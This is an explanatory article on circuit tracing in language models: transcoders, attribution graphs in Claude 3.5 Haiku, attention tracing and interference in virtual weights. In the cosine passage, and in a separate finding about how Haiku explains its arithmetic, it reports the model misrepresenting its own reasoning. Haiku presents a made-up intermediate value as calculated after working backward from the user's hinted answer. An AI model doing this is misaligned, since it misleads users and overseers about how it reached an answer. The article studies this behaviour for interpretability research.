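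| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the CLT | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average number active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Training a CLT takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that it would take about 210 hours on an H100 data-centre chip for an open model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion.

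### From a global replacement to a local one

Substituting the CLT for every MLP layer gives a replacement model. This model is a global object because it can run on any text, using the same features and weights each time and recomputing its attention patterns. But it is rather inaccurate. On a varied set of prompts, the replacement for the 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original about 50% of the time. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text may be higher. Small reconstruction errors in one layer also change the input to the next, and the CLT's training didn't include such altered inputs.

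To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a second version, the local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and normalisation denominators (the numbers it divides by to rescale the residual stream before each layer), and hold both fixed in the new model. Then, at every layer and token, they add a constant equal to the real MLP output minus the CLT's reconstruction.

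The local replacement model matches the original exactly on that prompt, but only because the constants correct the CLT's errors. Suppose an MLP outputs 5 and the CLT predicts 4, so the constant is 1. If the MLP outputs 7 on another prompt and the CLT predicts 5, adding the old constant gives 6 instead of 7. This is why Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation. The features and their weights are the same for every prompt, while the attention patterns, denominators and error terms are specific to one.

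### Edges and pruning

The nodes of the attribution graph are the active features at each token, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the most likely outputs. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

A_{s→t} = a_s w_{s→t}

where a_s is the activation of s and w_{s→t} is the weight between the two in the local replacement model. To calculate w, you take the vectors that s writes and multiply them by a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that describes how small changes in one vector change another. Here it carries the vectors through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. You then take the inner product with the direction that t reads.

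The edges into a feature add up exactly to its input before JumpReLU. For example, if three sources have activations of 2, 1 and 4 and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.1, their edges are 1, 0.3 and −0.4, and the feature's input is 0.9. Part of each weight w is the virtual weight through the residual stream alone, which is the same on every prompt. The rest comes from paths through attention heads and changes with their attention patterns.

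Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so most of them have to go. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If M is the matrix of these scaled edges, the influence of one node on another along paths of every length is

M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

To prune the graph, researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold while reducing the behaviour explained by 20%. But "behaviour explained" is a score calculated from the graph. Wang and colleagues ran the IOI circuit alone to check whether it still gave the right output, and nobody has done this with the pruned graph.

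A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers group features with similar roles into "supernodes" by hand and draw a simpler diagram of those. The diagram is readable, but it depends on the researchers' judgement about which differences between features matter.

### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95, and its attribution graph contains several parallel paths. One path computes the final digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for adding such a pair, which activates features for a sum ending in 5. Other paths estimate the sum's magnitude at various levels of precision. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. Together, the paths favour 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

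The network needs the middle step, which Ameisen and colleagues compare to a lookup table, because a feature that reads the two numbers directly can't reliably detect a particular sum. Before JumpReLU, the input to such a feature is one amount from the first number plus another from the second. Suppose the feature detected a sum of 5, so that its input was above the threshold for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 combine the same four amounts, so at least one of them must also be above the threshold, and the feature would activate on a wrong sum. This argument applies to all addition problems, although the graph covers only one.

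To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues set groups of features in Haiku itself to the negative of their original values. When they did this to the features for "ends in 6", activity fell along the whole final-digit path but hardly changed in the magnitude path, and the model confidently answered 98, with the tens digit still right. This is good evidence for two separable paths, but the experiment doesn't fully explain the wrong answers. The 8 is the final digit of 9 + 9, which would fit the model using the 9 twice, but suppressing "ends in 9" produced 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

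When asked how it got 95, Haiku instead describes adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the answer in that conversation and found the same features as on the shorter prompt. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data, through a separate process from learning to add.

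Addition also let Ameisen and colleagues check their feature labels thoroughly. There are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99, so they recorded each feature's activation on all of them. They found that they had mislabelled some features when they relied on examples of ordinary text. One feature was for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, for instance, but they had labelled it as representing a sum ending in 5.

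Some parts of the graph also matter well beyond arithmetic prompts. Lindsey and colleagues found the same 6-and-9 feature active in astronomical tables and academic citations. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model has to predict the year 1995. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced the 6-and-9 features with ones for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The feature thus has a fairly general role, but confirming its role in citations required a new graph and a new experiment. How the model recognises that a citation calls for addition is still unknown.

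### Testing whether the replacement is faithful

Experiments on the original model are essential because a replacement can give the right outputs by a different mechanism. Suppose that an MLP computes g, one of the two XOR networks from the discussion of attribution, and that a transcoder trained only on zeros and ones has learned the other, h. The reconstruction error on those inputs is zero. Starting from (1, 1), lowering x₁ to 0.5 changes both outputs to 0.5, so this experiment would not reveal the difference. Lowering both inputs to 0.5 would, because g then gives 0 and h gives 1. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a note from Anthropic in July 2025, is about transcoders that go wrong.

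Ameisen and colleagues measured faithfulness in two ways. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 means identical orderings. They also made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, and compared the resulting changes in activations. The cosine similarity was about 0.8 out of 1 one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so long chains of steps in a graph are less trustworthy than short ones.

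Some successful interventions are also weaker evidence than they seem. Researchers usually keep the attention patterns fixed and clamp the MLP outputs in the layers where they intervene. If the graph has an edge from feature A to feature B, suppressing A will then lower B almost automatically, because the experiment repeats the calculation that produced the edge. The informative results are the later effects on the output and on the features that B should affect.

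The researchers also often had to set features to large negative values to change the output, and they usually reported the range of layers where the effect was largest. These tests can show that a group of features pushes the output in the predicted direction, but they are much weaker evidence that the edge sizes are right.

In the Copenhagen example, the ordinary transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another over several layers. If the original model works that way, the CLT's shorter paths leave out real steps, which is part of why its graph is easier to read.

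### Case studies in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues used the method to study a range of behaviours in Haiku. Their simplest example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, an intermediate step that a memorised answer would not need. The Texas features then combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning.

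They then replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is a stronger test than an ablation because the hypothesis predicted a specific new answer, whereas damaging almost any important part of a model can stop it from giving the original answer.

In another case, Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, which suggests that Haiku planned the rhyme before starting the second line rather than looking for one at the last word. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. Lindsey and colleagues also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word 70% of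 the time. However, they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because Haiku doesn't always plan or because the CLT has no features for some of the words.

In the study of hallucination, in which a model makes up facts, some features matter because they are inactive. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku responds that it can't find a record of such a person. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default in conversations, and features for familiar people or known answers suppress it. For Michael Jordan, the group is suppressed and the model answers "Basketball". When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

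This may explain some natural hallucinations. For example, Haiku attributed a well-known paper to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who didn't write it. Several of the familiarity features were active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. Karpathy's name may have activated these features even though the model lacked the relevant fact. But activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, so the traced circuit is incomplete.

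The graphs can also show that a model's written reasoning differs from its computation. In one prompt, the user asked Haiku to multiply cos(23423) by 5 and suggested that the answer was 4. Haiku can't calculate that cosine directly. It wrote 0.8 as if it had calculated it, but the graph showed that it got this number by dividing the suggested answer by 5. When the researchers changed the suggestion, the written calculation changed to match.

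Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that this rate is hard to measure and that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanism. The published cases are good evidence that Haiku can plan a rhyme or reason in two steps, but because they are selected successes, they don't show how often it does.

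It is also unclear how to combine graphs for different prompts. Lindsey and colleagues asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese and found similar diagrams for all three. Of the 27 features in the groups that the languages shared, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were important enough to appear in all three pruned graphs. Ameisen and colleagues collected 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all of them. A diagram shows "say during" as a single supernode, but the features in it differ between prompts. Larger CLTs had even more specific features, so enlarging the dictionary can make this problem worse.

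### The missing attention circuits

The biggest gap in the original method is that, because it freezes attention, a graph records what moves from one token to another but not why the head attended there. The attention pattern, which people often treat as an explanation in itself, does not show why the model attended to that token, as *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) points out.

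Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku answers "Sally", and the graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" straight to the output. This edge is correct, but it leaves out the interesting part, which is how the model found the word that followed "Aunt" before (induction). Similarly, when the model answers "B" to a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model chose that option. Ameisen and colleagues found that this problem made the graphs essentially useless on many prompts.

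Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed it four months later. A head compares a query vector from the token doing the attending with a key vector from each token it could attend to. The score for a pair of tokens is

score = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

where x_q and x_k are the residual streams at the two tokens and W_QK is a matrix of weights. If an SAE writes each stream as a sum of features, plus a bias and an error term, the score splits into a sum over pairs:

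Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (v_iᵀ W_QK u_j) + terms with a bias or an error

Here a_i and b_j are the feature activations at the two tokens, and v_i and u_j are the features' directions. Each term is the amount by which one pair of features raised or lowered the score. With 100 active features at each token, there are 10,000 terms for every head, so researchers rank them and look at the largest. They also calculate how much each head contributed to an edge in the graph, so they know which heads to examine.

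In the example about Aunt Sally, one set of heads marked "Sally" as the name of an aunt. Other heads then attended from the second "Aunt" to names in general, and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys of the relevant heads, the model predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally". On the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to tokens with a "correct answer" feature. Moving that feature to another option changed the model's answer. It remained unclear how the model identified the correct answer, because much of that part of the graph consisted of error terms.

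The method also revealed a mechanism the researchers hadn't expected. When Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, some attention heads attend from the colour to "banana" if the two match, and others do so if they clash. Haiku seems to use these heads instead of recalling the banana's colour and then comparing it with the one in the question. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads behaved similarly on "18+5=23?", which suggests they check for agreement more generally, though two kinds of question are too few to establish that.

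To keep track of individual heads in these explanations, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with SAEs on the residual stream at every layer. The attributions through MLP layers are then no longer linear, so they may be harder to interpret and even more specific to the prompt. The scores also only partly explain a head's attention, since a token can receive a large share of it either because its own score is high or because the other tokens' scores are low.

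Researchers have tried other ways to deal with attention:

- In April 2025, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread described multitoken transcoders, which can stand in for an attention layer by combining the patterns of several heads. Kamath and colleagues found that substitutes of this kind accumulated more error.
- *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further so that its heads made fewer connections. In ten graphs, explaining 90% of the attribution took 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads. Each graph took minutes to compute instead of hours. The graphs describe the retrained model, however, which may work differently from the original.
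- *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits attention scores into contributions from pairs of weight components instead of pairs of features.
- HeadVis, a tool released on the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2026, lets researchers examine a head on a broad range of text, where it may behave quite differently than on a single task.

Attribution graphs have gaps other than attention. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so they couldn't trace why the model refused. The CLT was probably trained on little text like it. This limits the method's use on unusual inputs, where a local explanation would be most valuable. Ordinary graphs also omit inactive features, so the researchers found the suppressed "can't answer" features only by comparing prompts about known and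 unknown people.

### A replication on a known circuit

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the method on completing a range of years, a task researchers had already analysed by hand in GPT-2 small. The prompt was "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The earlier researchers had found neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones, with a dividing line that depends on the start year.

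Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with about 590,000 features, and its replacement model matched GPT-2's output on 59% of tokens. The researchers made an attribution graph for the prompt with the start year 1711, chose the features that most affected the output, and measured what those features did for about 100 start years. This design is useful because it checks a local finding on other prompts from the same task.

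The features were clearly relevant, but less tidy than the neurons. One of the most influential promoted large numbers, especially those above 60, almost regardless of the start year. It promoted 62 even when the start year was 90. Another was active only for start years from 6 to 14 and promoted endings from about 10 to 30. A third affected the output only when the start year was 11. One influential feature even favoured small numbers, which seems wrong for the task.

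Goodfire suspects that many similar features cover other start years. If so, the graph for 1711 shows only a few of them, and someone who saw only that graph could not tell whether the model had a general rule for comparing years. The neurons found earlier look more like such a rule. But the earlier study combined statistics from many prompts, while Goodfire selected its features using one, and Goodfire notes that averaging might have removed some irrelevant features. The comparison therefore doesn't settle whether the CLT splits a general mechanism into pieces or whether one prompt is a poor way to find it.

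The replication also found a feature that promoted even endings after odd start years. In ordinary text, it was active just before the second half of a contrast, such as "cons" in "pros and cons". Nobody was looking for this feature, which supports using such dictionaries for exploration.

### Open tools and new uses

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues released *circuit-tracer* (2025), a library for tracing circuits in open models with up to 14 billion parameters, along with a version on the website Neuronpedia that requires no programming. They repeated the Dallas experiment on Gemma-2 2B, a small model from Google. The model initially gave "Austin" a probability of 44%. After they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, "Sacramento" became the most likely answer, at 30%. Arora and colleagues had found a similar two-step circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, as *ADAG* (2026) notes,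 so the intermediate step isn't unique to Haiku.

Reading the graphs is still slow, so some recent work uses language models for part of it. *ADAG* automatically groups the units in a graph and describes what activates each group and what the group promotes. It processed a whole dataset of questions about state capitals. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) includes a screening step in which a language model scores graphs for signs of something interesting, such as a hidden intermediate concept or a mechanism that contradicts the model's own account. Automation makes it practical to examine many more prompts. But a fluent description of a graph can still be wrong, as Khan and colleagues found with agents that explain circuits, so the interventions remain necessary.

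Long conversations are another practical problem because the number of active features grows with the length of the text. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) builds graphs from features averaged over a whole turn. One test used a 12-paragraph set of instructions and eight questions, each designed to draw on one paragraph. Every question raised the attribution to its paragraph above the level for a neutral question. The instructions were artificial and clearly separated, so real ones would make a harder test. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) instead traces selected tokens in a model's written reasoning to look for sentences that don't match the computation behind them.

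Researchers have also applied the method beyond text. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to Gemma 3 models that read images, where computing the graph for a simple question about a picture takes about 20 minutes on one H100. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) traces features in models trained on data from individual cells, and *DifFRACT* (2026) traces them in FLUX.1, an image generator. *DifFRACT* still treats attention patterns as constants, so, like the first graphs of language models, its graphs don't explain how those patterns form.

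All of these tools make local explanations easier to produce, but a large collection of graphs is not yet a global explanation. Hanna and colleagues write that nobody knows how to combine the circuits for individual inputs into one coherent mechanism for a task. No feature appears in the graphs for all 12 "during" prompts, so keeping only the shared features would have left nothing. Averaging the edges would give a result that depends on the choice of prompts.

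## Reading the weights between features across all prompts

Researchers can look for a global explanation in the virtual weights instead of combining attribution graphs. A virtual weight is the part of an edge that is the same on every prompt, and researchers can calculate it without running the model on any text. Virtual weights are hard to read because many of the largest ones connect features that seem unrelated. If they were easy to read, they would describe how features interact in every context.

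### The fixed part of a connection

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a feature for Polish surnames. Patching on one input might show that this feature activates a later feature, but it can't rule out that a feature for English surnames also activates the later feature, or that the Polish feature is sometimes active without having that effect.

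A virtual weight answers part of this question. When a transcoder feature s has activation a_s, it adds a_s d_s to the residual stream, where d_s is its decoder vector. A later feature t reads the stream by taking its inner product with an encoder vector e_t. Because the stream is a sum, the contribution of s to the input of t is

e_t · (a_s d_s) = a_s (d_s · e_t)

The activation a_s depends on the prompt, but the virtual weight V_st = d_s · e_t depends only on the trained weights. If d_s = (1, 2, 0) and e_t = (0.5, 0.25, 3), the virtual weight is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 1, so an activation of 3 adds 3 to the input of t on any prompt. A CLT feature writes a separate vector d_s,ℓ to each layer ℓ, so the formula first adds up the vectors that it writes before t reads the stream:

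V_st = (Σ_{ℓ_s ≤ ℓ < ℓ_t} d_s,ℓ) · e_t

In most models, normalisation also multiplies all the inputs to t by a factor that varies with the prompt, but their proportions don't change.

The method needs transcoders because an SAE feature before an MLP layer connects to one after it through the layer's neurons, and the strength of that connection changes with the input. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that averaging the strength over many inputs loses how much the connection matters on any one of them. With transcoders, the virtual weight measures the connection in general, and the activation shows how much it matters on a particular input.

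Information can also travel from s to t through an attention head. In that case the contribution is

a_s × A × (d_sᵀ W_OV e_t)

where A is the share of attention that the target's token gives to the source's token, and W_OV is the matrix that the head applies to whatever it moves. The last factor is fixed, but A changes with the prompt. For this reason, the global weights that Ameisen and colleagues studied cover only direct connections through the residual stream.

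### Early circuits with fixed edges

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) call this property "edge invariance" in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. They reason that if a feature's main source is active on a new input, the feature will probably be active again, unless the input also activates something with a negative edge to the feature.

One of their examples from GPT-2 small is a feature that is active inside square brackets, and more strongly when the brackets are nested. A feature for "[" raises its activation and a feature for "]" lowers it, both mainly through the same attention head, which attends to brackets whatever the current token is. In the string "[1 1 1 [2] 3]", the "[" feature contributed 314% of the bracket feature's activation at the 3, and the "]" feature subtracted the most from it, so the circuit works like a rough counter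 of open brackets. This rule looks like it would hold in any text, though they tested it on a template.

They also traced IOI on two prompts that differ only in the order of the names. Both circuits used the same attention heads but completely different features. In "When John and Mary went to the store", a feature marks "Mary" as following "and". When "Mary" comes first, the model relies on a feature for people or objects likely to be the main topic. Franco and colleagues later found the same division with another method.

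Each edge has the same weight on every input, but Ge and colleagues chose which edges to include by looking at particular inputs. They acknowledge that their analysis might not generalise to other inputs. A global account would require a way to identify which connections matter without relying on a single prompt.

### Connections to tokens

Virtual weights are easiest to interpret when one end is a token, because tokens don't need to be interpreted themselves. Dunefsky and colleagues took a feature from the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small and calculated how much each token in the vocabulary would directly add to its input. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature detects European surnames, mostly Polish ones. Forming this hypothesis didn't require looking at any passages that activate the feature.

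*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain et al., 2025) automated this kind of reading with a method called WeightLens. It keeps only the connections that are much larger than the rest, collects the tokens they lead back to, and then runs the model to check that each token activates the feature. The resulting descriptions were at least as good as those that language models write from example passages, but only for features that respond to particular tokens. Many features depend on context instead, and their strongest connections were not always confirmed when the model ran.

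Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, studied how SAE features affect a model's output. In two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of the features mainly promote a coherent group of tokens, such as "freezer", "ice" and "cold". In Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from almost none in the early layers to more than half in the last. The exact shares mean little because they depend on cut-offs set at the median of one layer.

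These features do affect the model's output. Removing one changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other features of matched strength at the same position. However, Liu and Deng tested each feature on the prompt that activates it most, so their results show how large the effect can be but not how often it matters.

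### Why unrelated features have large weights

Virtual weights between two features are much harder to read. Ameisen and colleagues examined a feature in their 18-layer model that promotes the names of games. Some of its largest virtual weights connected it to related features, including one for Ultimate frisbee, but many connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

The likely cause is that far more features write to the residual stream than it has dimensions. Suppose 10,000 features write to a stream with 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 later features read from it, all along random unit vectors. A typical virtual weight would be about 0.03 in size, but the largest of the 100 million weights would be about 0.18 by chance alone.

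A weight between two features that never occur together doesn't affect the loss, so minimizing the loss doesn't remove it. Such features are also the safest to place in overlapping directions. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a small network on two groups of 100 features, with only one group appearing at a time. The weights between the groups varied more than those within each group, and some were very large and negative. Researchers call these unwanted connections interference weights, and the general phenomenon that produces them weight superposition.

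To see how common unused weights are, Ameisen and colleagues took 1,000 features from the addition graphs of the 18-layer model and ran about 150 million tokens of text through it. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together. This suggests that those weights are unused but doesn't prove it, because other text might activate both features. A large negative weight is even more ambiguous, since it may be the reason the two features are never active together.

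### Interference in networks with known answers

A network that represents five features as a pentagon in two dimensions is a small example of interference. It computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b), so the entries of WᵀW are the virtual weights between features. Reproducing the input requires only the weight from each feature to itself. The other weights exist because five features share two dimensions.

Olah, Turner and Conerly studied larger networks of this kind, in which they knew what the weights should be. They trained one with 100 features in 20 dimensions twice, from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. They then trained a network with 128 features in 16 dimensions to compute a more complicated function. Its useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size, as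 they seem to in language models, so no size cut-off could separate them.

The note considers two definitions of interference. One compares each weight with the value it would have if the features did not have to share dimensions. The other is based on whether removing the weight makes the loss worse. The two definitions can give different results. For example, if a weight should be 1 but is 0.7, the interference is −0.3 under the first definition, while the whole weight may count as useful under the second. Both require too much computation to apply to every weight in a large model, so researchers need substitutes that require less. Olah, Turner and Conerly describe all these results as very preliminary.

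Interference weights are still part of what the network computes, so a description that leaves them out is not strictly global. One hypothesis is that they contribute to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. If so, a description without them could be accurate for ordinary text but wrong for adversarial examples. Olah, Turner and Conerly think that people concerned with alignment can probably ignore interference weights, but are not fully convinced.

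### Restricting the domain to addition

Ameisen and colleagues tried two ways to reduce interference. The simpler way is to study only the features that are active in a narrow domain, which removes all connections to other features. They kept the features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 addition prompts they had used earlier to check their feature labels. In the 18-layer model, this left 2,931 features.

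Most of the virtual weights between these features made sense, and together they form a more general version of the graph for 36 + 59. The lookup-table features also directly promote answers with the matching final digit. Almost no features represent the complete answer until the last few layers. The model seems to combine several approximate rules instead of using one procedure for addition.

This is stronger evidence than a collection of graphs, because the prompts cover every sum in the domain and the weights do not depend on which sum the model is doing. But the analysis leaves out attention, and the prompts all have the same wording. Restricting it to one domain also assumes that someone already knows which domain to study. Repeating the analysis for every domain would not show how a feature behaves when domains mix, as when arithmetic appears in a citation.

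### Reweighting by co-activation

The other way is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how often and how strongly its two features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues used two such scores. The first, expected residual attribution (ERA), comes from Dunefsky and colleagues:

ERA_st = V_st × E[a_s · 1(a_t > 0)]

Here E is an average over the tokens of a large body of text, and 1(a_t > 0) equals 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. ERA is therefore the average contribution that s makes to t, counting only the tokens on which t is active. Because weak activations are often hard to interpret, the second score gives more weight to tokens on which t is strongly active. This is target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

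TWERA_st = V_st × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

Both scores are a virtual weight multiplied by a co-activation factor, which can completely change the ranking:

| | Virtual weight | Co-activation factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features never active together | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Features often active together | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |

Suppose t is active on 1% of tokens, always with a value of 2, and s has a value of 5 on those tokens. Then E[a_s a_t] is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 and E[a_t] is 0.02, so the TWERA factor is 0.1 / 0.02 = 5. The ERA factor for the same pair is only 0.05, because ERA also averages over the 99% of tokens on which t is inactive. ERA therefore favours common features, while TWERA can give a high score to a connection that matters only rarely.

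When Ameisen and colleagues sorted the game feature's connections by TWERA, many more of the top ones made sense. The connection to the Ultimate frisbee feature stayed near the top, and many unrelated ones dropped out. But some connections with extremely small virtual weights also scored high, so TWERA does much more than remove interference. It also promotes connections between features that often occur together, even if one barely affects the other.

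TWERA also handles inhibition badly. If s always turns t off completely, the two are never active together, so the score is zero. In Haiku, for example, features for known answers suppress the "can't answer" features. If that suppression were always complete, both ERA and TWERA would miss the connection, although it is one of the main steps in the mechanism.

ERA and TWERA are no longer independent of context, either, because they describe typical behaviour on a particular set of inputs. Golimblevskaia and colleagues object that TWERA is sensitive to the dataset. The same weights would have different co-activation factors on a dataset of mostly code than on one of mostly poetry.

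### Every virtual weight in a one-layer model

Neither repair shows that a given weight in a real language model is interference. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, tested this directly by training a transformer small enough to study in full on English text and code. It has one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream. They left out normalisation, so the virtual weights are exact. They trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to replace the MLP layer, and added its error back separately.

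They then wrote out every virtual weight. The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and room for 1,024 positions, which makes 5,120 possible inputs, and it has four attention heads. This gives six families of weights:

| From | To | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Current token or position | Next-token logit | 21.0 million |
| Current token or position | Transcoder feature | 21.0 million |
| Transcoder feature | Next-token logit | 16.8 million |
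| Attended token or position, for each head | Next-token logit | 83.9 million |
| Attended token or position, for each head | Transcoder feature | 83.9 million |
| Token or position doing the attending, for each head | Token or position it could attend to | 104.9 million |

The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters in the original model. Each pair now has its own weight, whereas all the pairs in the original share the same 256 dimensions.

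Turner and colleagues measure two properties of these weights. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. They estimate it as

½ E[Var_p(a)]

where a lists how much the weight adds to each logit and Var_p is the variance under the model's output probabilities p. This approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs with and without the weight. For a weight w from a source with activation s to a single logit j, it becomes

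½ w² E[s² p_j (1 − p_j)]

Suppose the weight and the source activation are both 1. If the model gives token j a probability of 0.5, the expression inside the average contributes ½ × 0.25 = 0.125 nats (the usual unit of loss for language models). If the probability is 0.001, it contributes about 0.0005 nats, roughly 250 times less. A large weight to a token that is never plausible in that context therefore has little effect.

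A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the researchers ablate it, so a negative value means the model predicts better without the weight. Helpfulness is a more direct measure than effectiveness, but it takes a lot of data to estimate because a typical weight improves predictions on some tokens and worsens them on others. The researchers calculated effectiveness for all 331 million weights, but helpfulness only for selected groups and random samples.

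### From "IN" to "utions"

Given "ACETYLCHOLIN", whose last token is "IN", the model should predict "E" to complete the name of a neurotransmitter. Three paths contribute to the prediction: a direct one from the current token and position, one through attention, and one through the MLP layer. Each gives its largest boost to a different wrong answer (" Mrs", "ely" and "ATION"), but all three also boost "E" somewhat, and together they make it the most likely token.

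The largest direct virtual weight from the token "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Every time this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. It is about 1,000 times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths usually make "utions" very unlikely. When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights by effectiveness instead of size, the top of the list consisted of plausible endings in capital letters, with "T" first and "E" second. As far as they know, nobody had previously identified a specific interference weight in a trained transformer by measuring its effect on the loss.

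The size of a weight is misleading for some features but not others. For a feature active on Chinese text, the largest weights led to the expected characters and punctuation, and sorting by effectiveness hardly changed the list. For a feature active at the ends of French and other European words, the largest weights led to Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moved the weights to Arabic script down the list, but harmful weights remained mixed in with helpful ones.

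A third feature is active on line breaks in blocks of computer code. Its most effective weights show that it relies on attention to identify the text as code, and that strong negative weights from other whitespace tokens stop it from responding to them. Its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text, but position affects the feature both directly and through attention, and these two effects almost exactly cancel. Each position weight correctly describes one connection, but someone who read it without the other path could wrongly conclude that the feature detects where in a document the line break is.

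### Many weights remain after pruning

Turner and colleagues sampled 1,111 weights across the whole range of effectiveness. The least effective had almost no influence on the loss, those in the middle were a mixture of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. Within each family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. However, there was no gap between effective and ineffective weights that could serve as a cutoff.

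Still, deleting the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss on new text by only about 0.01 nats, and deleting 85% raised it by 0.07, from a starting loss of 3.38. Deleting the smallest weights instead raised the loss far more. But deleting the least effective 85% still leaves about 50 million weights, far more than the original model's 2.9 million parameters. Keeping only 1%, roughly the original number of parameters, made the model's predictions much worse.

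A better score might allow more pruning, so the researchers estimated the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen weights over a billion tokens. Of these, 47.6% had a positive average and 12.7% had no effect. Random noise would make about half of the averages positive even if no weight mattered, so the 47.6% alone is weak evidence that those weights help. But when the researchers counted only weights whose helpfulness was statistically distinguishable from zero, the helpful ones still made up tens of percent of the sample, which corresponds to tens of millions of weights in the whole model.

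Most of these weights help only a little. If the sample is representative, 2.43% of the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% account for 99%. The smaller share is about 8 million of the 331 million weights, still nearly three times the size of the original model. Nobody has tested a model with only those weights, because finding them would require measuring the helpfulness of every weight. The estimate also adds up the effects of removing one weight at a time, and removing millions together could do more damage than the sum of those effects.

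### Looking for better units

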